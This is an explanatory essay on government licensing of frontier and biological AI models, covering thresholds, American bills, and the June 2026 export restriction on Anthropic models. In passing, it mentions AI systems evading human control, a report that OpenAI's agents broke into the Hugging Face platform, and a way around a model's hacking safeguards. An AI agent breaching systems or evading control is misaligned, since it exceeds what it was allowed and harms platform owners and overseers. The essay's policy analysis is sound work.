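# Licensing AI and biological-risk models: effects on competition among firms and countries

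## What it means to license an AI model

An AI license is government permission that is legally required to develop, release or export an AI model. (In software, "license" often means a copyright owner's consent to use a program, which is a different thing.) Most commercial activity needs no such permission. A firm can write and sell a program without asking anyone, and it faces legal consequences only if something goes wrong. Under a license requirement, the firm must wait for approval, and going ahead without it is illegal even if no one is harmed. Governments already regulate drugs, banks and airlines this way.

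Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, calls a license an "act of exclusion" in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). One of his examples is a 1552 English law that required alehouse keepers to get a license, to curb "abuses and disorders" in their houses. The requirement kept some people out of the trade and put duties on those who stayed. Much of the argument over AI licensing is about which of these effects would be larger.

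Several weaker instruments let developers release models without the government's permission. Under registration, a developer tells the government what it is building but doesn't have to wait for approval. Under disclosure, it must publish or report certain facts, such as its safety plans and its accidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, compares. Under liability, a developer may release any model but must pay if a court holds it responsible for harm. Under voluntary review, government testers see the model before release, but only if the developer agrees. However, registration works much like licensing if officials can strike a firm from the register, and voluntary review becomes a de facto license once firms think it too risky to skip.

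### Four things a government can license

A license can apply to the developer, the model, the export or the user, and each choice burdens competition at a different point.

A developer license resembles a bank license. The firm qualifies once, and the license covers what it later builds unless the regulator withdraws the license. A new firm bears the cost of qualifying when it enters the market, when it may have nothing to sell yet.

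A model license resembles drug approval in that the firm must apply again for each product and face the delay each time. Smith (2024) notes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a government could require separate licenses for assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data center, while OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

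An export license is permission to send a controlled item abroad or give it to a foreign person. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as a "deemed export". Such a rule may also affect the home market, even though it formally restricts only exports. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the American public lost access as well. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic.

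A user license applies to the customer. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed an "application license", under which anyone building a product on an approved model would declare its purpose and the sector it serves. The proposal is part of an older dispute over whether to regulate models or their uses. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models want to put the burden on a few developers so that everyone else can adopt the technology freely. Carnegie adds that rules on uses can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so. A user license would burden a hospital or a small software company far more than a license on the model it rents.

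### Frontier models, biological models and open weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist. The term entered policy through *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. They added a second condition, that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include evading human control and helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

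The two elements increasingly cover different sets of firms, which matters for competition. A license that covers only the best models of the day will always apply to a handful of firms, because last year's models drop out of it as the leaders advance. But the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling while the ability stays just as dangerous, so a license that covers every model able to help make a weapon will apply to more firms each year.

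A biological model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and used to predict or design biological molecules. AlphaFold 2, which Google's laboratory DeepMind announced in November 2020, predicts the shapes of proteins. Two years later, a group of researchers released OpenFold, a freely available model of similar ability that needed much less training data. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models of this kind out of their definition of frontier models. They recognized that narrow models can be dangerous, and cited a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for toxic molecules. But they thought narrow models call for more targeted rules. A license written for frontier models may therefore not cover biological ones.

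Both kinds of model can be open or closed. Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its maker's computers, and customers use it through a service that the maker can monitor, change or switch off. Open weights help small competitors considerably, since a startup can build on them without paying for training. They also make a license irrevocable in practice, because a regulator cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

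### The case for asking permission first

The usual reason for a license is an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A developer keeps the revenue from releasing a model, but if the model helps someone start an epidemic, the victims bear most of the loss.

Liability ought to make the developer bear that loss, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a release carries a probability *p* of a disaster costing *H*, and the developer has assets *A*, smaller than *H*. Society's expected loss is *pH*, but the developer's is at most *pA*, and no lawsuit can make it pay the difference, *p*(*H* − *A*). As a hypothetical example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster costs society $1 billion on average, while a firm worth $50 billion has an expected loss of at most $50 million. That firm would gain by releasing a model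 it expected to earn $100 million from. A license gives the decision to an official who is supposed to count all of *H*.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to justify exempting firms just because they are small. The less a firm owns, the more of the loss it leaves to others, so by this reasoning a startup with a dangerous model needs a license more than a large company does. A startup can be exempted if its models are too weak to do such damage, though its models may become more capable.

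Another argument for licensing is that penalties imposed after a model's release can come too late. Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities can be discovered only after release, that users find ways around safeguards, and that models spread. When Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted them on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms, and a later fine would not have undone the leak.

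None of this supports licensing ordinary models. Anderljung and colleagues limited their proposal to the highest-risk activities and thought that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang 2024) argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information corrects much of the harm from faults such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would damage this competition. That may be right about misinformation, but the argument does not extend to biological risk, because competition does not undo an epidemic.

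### The debate of 2023 and 2024

The idea reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham observed that nobody may simply build a nuclear power plant and asked whether AI tools should need a license too. Altman agreed, and later proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the license away. Altman (2023) used looser language in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, where he referred to "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold and asked policymakers to consider how to license on a global scale.

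Altman argued that a threshold would protect small firms. He told the senators that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while startups, independent researchers and open-source projects worked under lighter rules. He expected few companies to build the most capable models anyway because of the resources required. He saw some advantage in that, since a regulator would have fewer firms to watch, but he also wanted consumers to have a choice.

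Others in the room were less sure about licensing. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, favored a safety review like the one for new drugs but warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer the regulator to their own benefit. He said rules could be so heavy that "only the big players can do it." Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up captured and proposed letting injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules on risky uses and saw no need for a new agency, though she acknowledged that some tools might need a license.

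Two months later, a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller design, with a license to deploy a frontier model widely and perhaps another to develop one. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have been among the first applicants. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can increase the power of established firms, and suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply. Later in 2023 Hawley, despite his doubts about agencies, joined Senator Richard Blumenthal in a bipartisan framework that called for licensing advanced models. Smith, who was sympathetic to the idea, warned that overly broad restrictions could lock in the dominance of a few companies.

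The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made an early case against licensing in AI Snake Oil's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule and that falling costs would soon make those developers too numerous to police. Falcon, then among the best open models, had taken 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about $800,000 at the lowest rental price they found, $1.44 per chip per hour. In their view, licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most and leave the best models to a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan also regarded the lobbying for licensing as a form of regulatory capture in itself.

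These objections can both hold if honest firms obey the license and dishonest ones do not. Even an unenforceable license would then concentrate the market by removing law-abiding small competitors, without stopping the dangerous actors. How far this holds depends on the threshold. The cost figures are for a fixed level of ability, and a threshold that rises with the frontier would not have covered a model like Falcon.

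Wheeler drew on his experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the radio spectrum. In his account, those licenses shut out competitors, enriched their holders and gave them political power, which they used to weaken their own obligations. He expected "pirate AI" built on free models, like the pirate radio station his agency once found in a Brooklyn attic, run with a laptop and a transmitter. He would keep the safety standards and the agency from Altman's plan but drop the license. His evidence on capture is first-hand, but the comparison is weaker on exclusion. The FCC has to ration licenses because two stations on one frequency interfere with each other, and a safety license needs no such quota. The cost of qualifying can still shut firms out, but how many would have to be measured, since it can't be inferred from radio licensing.

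In May 2025, Altman asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his appearance there two years earlier.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has not enacted a license for AI models, but the United States has something close to one. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory license. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is now voluntary in name only, and ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also describes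 a de facto licensing scheme. As of October, the government had not published the terms of the review (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). China and the European Union have their own rules. The dispute of 2023 has therefore turned into three practical questions. The first is whether licensing helps incumbents that can afford to comply or newcomers that a threshold might spare. The second is which countries gain; Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits could give Chinese developers a victory in foreign markets. The third is whether any government can enforce a license against developers who are abroad or who never apply.

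## The steps of a licensing process

A full licensing process would begin before a company trains its model and continue for as long as people use it. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a process for frontier models, adapted from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It uses the general term "approval regulation" for licensing in which a regulator grants a license on the evidence of experiments. The argument for copying aviation is its safety record, which *Certified Safe* puts at two deaths in US commercial flying since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. That record depended on pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers as well as certification, and it ended in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people.

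### One model from application to revocation

Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a company that plans to train a model above the regulator's threshold first needs a training authorization from the regulator. This document records the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities will grow during training, and proof that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Requiring authorization before training helps prevent theft, because someone can steal the weights long before the company releases the model. The estimates favor companies that have trained large models before, because they can extrapolate from earlier runs.

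While the model trains, the regulator and the company write a certification basis, which is a list of requirements for legal release. The regulator sets each requirement, and the company plans an experiment to show that the model meets it. A requirement might be that the model does not help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the experiment might compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. The experiments take place after training, and the company gets approval only if the results show that the model meets every requirement.

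The hard part is listing the conditions that make a frontier model safe to release. Aviation regulators have decades of accidents to learn from, but nobody has a complete list for frontier models. *Certified Safe* counts both the list and the reliability of the experiments among its five main challenges. Because the company helps to plan the tests, the first applicant has considerable influence over what counts as evidence. Later applicants can save money by copying its tests, but those tests may not suit their own models.

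The decision depends on the deadline as well as the evidence. The American drug law of 1938 required companies to submit proof of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a drug. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days. When an agency has a deadline to refuse a product, missing it means approval, so an understaffed agency lets products through. If a product is instead refused unless the agency approves it, an understaffed agency holds products back, which hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten.

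If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of legal release, with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards. The conditions might limit who can use the model or require the company to watch for misuse. A company with a closed model can meet such conditions, but one that publishes its weights immediately gives up control of the model. Any condition that requires continuing supervision therefore effectively bans open weights, even if the regulator didn't intend to.

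Monitoring has to cover the company's own use of the model as well as its customers'. *Certified Safe* warns that a company might use a model internally without approval, a warning that has become more relevant since 2024. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on newly published company data, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A license that applied only at release would not cover the stronger model. It would also favor large laboratories over startups that need sales, because large laboratories can use an unreleased model to speed up their own research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so the evaluators could test such models before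 release.

Revocation is the step where software differs most from older products. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, but over 100 people were dead by the time they had retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. A regulator can revoke a closed model's license much faster, by ordering the company to switch off the service, though it cannot recall open weights. However, revoking a closed model's license harms competition because customers who built products on the model lose their supplier. This risk gives customers reason to prefer a company with several licensed models, which favors large suppliers even if the regulator never revokes a license.

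### Computation as a threshold

These steps apply only to models above the threshold, which makes the threshold the most important choice for competition. Most American proposals define it by computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common approximation for this number, *C*, is *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the usual American threshold of 10²⁶.

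A company can work out how much computation a model will use before training, when there is no model to test, and a startup can quickly see that it is exempt. But computation is only a proxy for danger. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, used the 10²⁶ threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research had found models above this level especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of the bill saw the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

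The next advance came from training models to reason before replying, not from making them larger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to do this by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good answers). A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to think, so part of their ability comes from computation that users pay for after training, which a threshold on training computation doesn't count.

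Even the total computation used in training has become hard to define. Companies now generate artificial training data with other models, and training runs sometimes fail and restart from an earlier point. A regulator must decide whether to count the computation that produced the data and the work lost in failed runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a licensed model that discovers a better design, which the company then uses to train a new model with less computation than the threshold. The new model might be more dangerous than the licensed one and need no license. States could resolve these questions differently, so that a model needs approval in one state but not in another. Companies would have reason to choose the counting method that keeps them exempt, and regulators would have to audit training runs to catch them.

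In December 2026 Anthropic provided the clearest evidence so far that the threshold is becoming less effective. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The threshold may therefore still cover Anthropic's very best models, but it misses others that are close behind them. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, although computation remains perhaps the most important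 resource for AI research as a whole.

How quickly a threshold erodes depends on how fast training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today falls below a threshold *T* after ln(*C*/*T*)/ln(*g*) years. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations and *g* is 3. It would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ in one year and a threshold of 10²⁵ in about three, so setting the threshold ten times lower adds about two years.

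Anthropic has asked for that cut since June 2026. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company wants a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. He also says that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on 10²⁶ alone.

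A fixed threshold can also cover too many firms. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁶ operations, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would then waste attention on firms well behind the frontier. Whether these firms should need a license depends on its purpose. A regulator worried about weapons should still license them, but one worried about unknown risks at the frontier can exempt them.

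### Measured capability and the size of the firm

An alternative is to test what a model can do and require a license if it can do something dangerous. This ties the rule to the harm and covers small firms with dangerous models. However, nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a capability threshold can govern release but not the start of training. It also requires agreement on which abilities are dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the value of regulation lies in learning about such abilities before they are obvious to everyone, and that value is lost if a rule applies only after they are proven.

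Pretraining loss is available somewhat earlier. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. They are debating voluntary limits, but the objections would also apply to a license.

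The main problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, while GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, so it would favor companies that get their results from reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects companies to respond by using more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could make those models less safe.

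Loss is also easy to manipulate, because a company can make its loss look worse without making its product worse. To get a low score on a broad test of ability, it would have to sell a weaker model or cheat, and an auditor is more likely to catch that cheating than a manipulated loss. This is a good argument for measuring the finished model, but by then the company has already paid to train it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the firm than each model. Under their "entity-based" approach, the rules apply to a developer when, for example, its annual spending on AI research or computation passes a certain level. They estimate that five to ten American firms were producing frontier systems in 2025. The law already regulates banks and insurers as firms, because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. Some dangers also have little to do with any single model, such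 as an employee who sabotages safety systems or the theft of a secret training method. Spending is easier to check than computation, since companies keep accounts.

This choice favors startups, and unlike a computation threshold, it doesn't start covering them just because chips get cheaper. Its weakness is that it misses small firms with dangerous models, which will become more common as costs fall. Firm size is a good guide to who will first develop a new capability, but not to who will have it two years later. A regulator could reasonably use spending to decide who needs permission to train a model, and measured capability to decide which models anyone may release.

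### What the American bills require

The most comprehensive bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. On June 2, its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title covered the governance of frontier AI. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and it was referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's legislative tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

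The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any firm that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register and pay a fee. A "very large" developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It must retain an independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Since a firm must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter either of the upper two tiers, a laboratory that spends $3 billion but has no revenue remains in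 the lowest tier.

The FRONTIER Act does not require a license for models. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration filing, but the filing contains little more than names, addresses and owners, and officials cannot reject a complete one or strike a firm from the register. The only license in the bill is for the verification organizations, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. They can lose the license if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. If few organizations qualify, the largest developers will have to compete for their time. The bill makes some provision for this by requiring a yearly government report on barriers to entering the verification market.

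The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, but courts may review only constitutional claims until the order becomes final. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones can bring ten years in prison.

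Under a system of emergency orders, unlike licensing, a company may go ahead until the government acts, and the government bears the burden of proof at the hearing. This is easier on new firms because they don't have to pay for an approval process in advance, but officials may learn of a danger only after release. That may be acceptable for closed models, but an order would come too late for open-weight models, even though the FRONTIER Act extends orders to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's answers.

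The threshold is the bill's weakest part. Officials may raise the limits for computation, revenue and spending, and must consider doing so every two years, but they may not lower them. After Kaplan's disclosure, this looks like the wrong direction. No firm enters any tier until it has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, so a company could spend billions, keep every run below that level and have no obligations under the bill. The emergency power has the same gap. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" and so sparing startups, but this is true only of the upper two tiers. The definition of a frontier model also requires broad training data and general use, which excludes most biological models, however much computation they use.

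Senators Hawley and Blumenthal came closer to a license with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory Energy Department program that would test models above a computation threshold before they could go on the market. A compulsory test is a license if officials can refuse release after a bad result. If a company only has to take the test, the rule is closer to disclosure, though few companies would want to release a model that had failed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, which, unlike a license, gives no advantage to firms that can afford to qualify.

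The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10²⁶ threshold, as 机器之心 notes, so both miss capable models that fall below it.

| Text | Threshold | Before release | Can officials stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | Computation | Permission to train, then permission to release | Yes, by withholding permission |
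| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Computation | Government testing | Yes, if it has skipped the test |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Computation, with more duties for bigger firms | Public report; registration if large | Yes, by emergency order |
| California and New York laws | Computation | Disclosure | No |

The FRONTIER Act would also limit what other authorities can do. States could not impose new disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers, and this ban expressly covers any certification or approval required before release. That would rule out a state license for catastrophic risks and spare firms the cost of meeting different rules in different states. At the federal level, any official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. The sponsors introduced this clause about six weeks after the Commerce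 Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models.

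## The US license requirement of June 2026 and the review system that followed

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to impose the first American license requirement on access to an AI model. It lifted the requirement 18 days later, on June 30, but every other developer had seen the government take a product off the market in one evening. After that, developers found it much harder to refuse a government review, even though it was officially voluntary.

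### The order of June 2

The change in policy began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that an earlier model, Mythos, was adept at finding software flaws, an ability criminals could use to attack critical computer networks. In early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump postponed an executive order on the subject that month, then signed it as Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The final order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier version, a cut that Politico called the industry's "latest victory", according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

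Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability. A developer can ask for this decision while still building the model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Even 30 days is long compared with the time between releases. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023.

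The tests cover only hacking. The ability to help someone design a dangerous virus would not make a model a covered frontier model, so most biological models fall outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order also leaves its central term undefined, relies on existing budgets and has gaps if a major developer declines to take part. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to the choice of agencies because intelligence and cyber-defense officials lead the work, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's established model testers, has only a supporting role.

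Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore creates no licensing power, but the president kept the powers that Congress had already granted, including the power to control exports.

### From the letter of June 12 to the reversal of June 30

According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The company presented it as a safer version of the more powerful Mythos 5, and had spent the preceding weeks testing its safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export license before giving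 any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic employees in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Both were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Lutnick had not restricted Americans' access, but Anthropic could not quickly tell its American users from its foreign ones. A company that sold only to a few hundred vetted businesses could probably have kept serving its American customers. An export license requirement of this kind is therefore a heavier burden on a mass-market seller than on a specialist, and is lightest on a firm that already checks who its users are.

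The two sides disagreed about the reason. A business partner of Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the flaw was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed that it showed no risk unique to Fable. He had less at stake than either party, though he works for an AI security company. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

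Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the decision. It argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can bypass, so if one narrow bypass justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, the same rule would stop nearly every new release. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise calls perfect resistance unattainable in practice. When a license depends on safeguards, the regulator can refuse every applicant, or any one it chooses, unless it specifies how much resistance is enough.

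Lutnick eased the requirement in a second letter on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees or to a list of named American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone. Restoring the model with weaker safeguards first makes sense if officials cared more about who had access than about what the model could do, since they could vet a list of organizations but not the general public. On June 30 the department lifted the requirement on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned to the public the same day. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the episode on the lack of a standard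 way to evaluate such risks and of any remedy milder than a shutdown.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, can send one to tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The Anthropic letter was far broader because it covered every foreigner in the world.

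Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but the risk from Chinese military intelligence doesn't explain why an ordinary user in Canada should need a license. The firm calls a requirement this broad unprecedented.

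The deemed-export rule extended the requirement to foreigners inside the United States, because it treats releasing controlled technology to them as exporting it to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the rule, an engineer in Seattle who shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague has exported it to France. The rule already affects tests of biological risk. Lawfare, a legal website, reports that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and that a laboratory may need government authorization to share certain biological information with them, even in its San Francisco office. Authorization can take a month or more, a long time for a company about to release a model.

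To apply this rule to Fable, the government has to identify what Anthropic was releasing. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the weights the clearest case, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein adds that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw, and would over time make it hard for American laboratories to hire foreign talent.

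The government could instead treat the model's answers as the export. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a frontier model can probably write some such information. Just Security has published an argument that a foreign adversary could get controlled designs by asking a public model for them, without ever having the weights. That would support a license for dangerous answers more than it supports Lutnick's letter, which required a license for the models themselves, whatever anyone asked them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that an answer a model has not yet written is only potential information, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release.

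That leaves access to the running model, which the letter restricted. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. A Fable user sends a question and gets a reply, but does not see the model's weights or design. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power. A court might give this little weight, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

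The government's best reply is probably distillation, in which a developer puts a huge number of questions to one model and trains another on the answers. The new model acquires some of the old one's abilities, so access can slowly transfer the technology. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, because it has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models. *Harvard Law Review* answers that the deemed export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison seems right as a reading of the rules but is less convincing as policy, because laboratories already have a commercial reason to distill each other's models. Even so, distillation would justify a limit on bulk questions, not a ban on a single foreign user.

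Open weights are even harder to control through export rules, which exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. According to *Harvard Law Review*, Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable. A company that publishes its weights has a much stronger claim to it. Export law therefore gives the government more power over developers that keep their models closed than over those that publish their weights.

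Rozenshtein's analysis is the most favorable of these to the government. He found the authority plausible, but he was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. *Harvard Law Review* and Mayer Brown worked from the letter's terms, and both have serious doubts about the authority. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington to overturn the requirement, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory authority. The department lifted the requirement a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide. The courts might then never resolve the doubts about the department's authority, and it would be free to try the same legal theory again.

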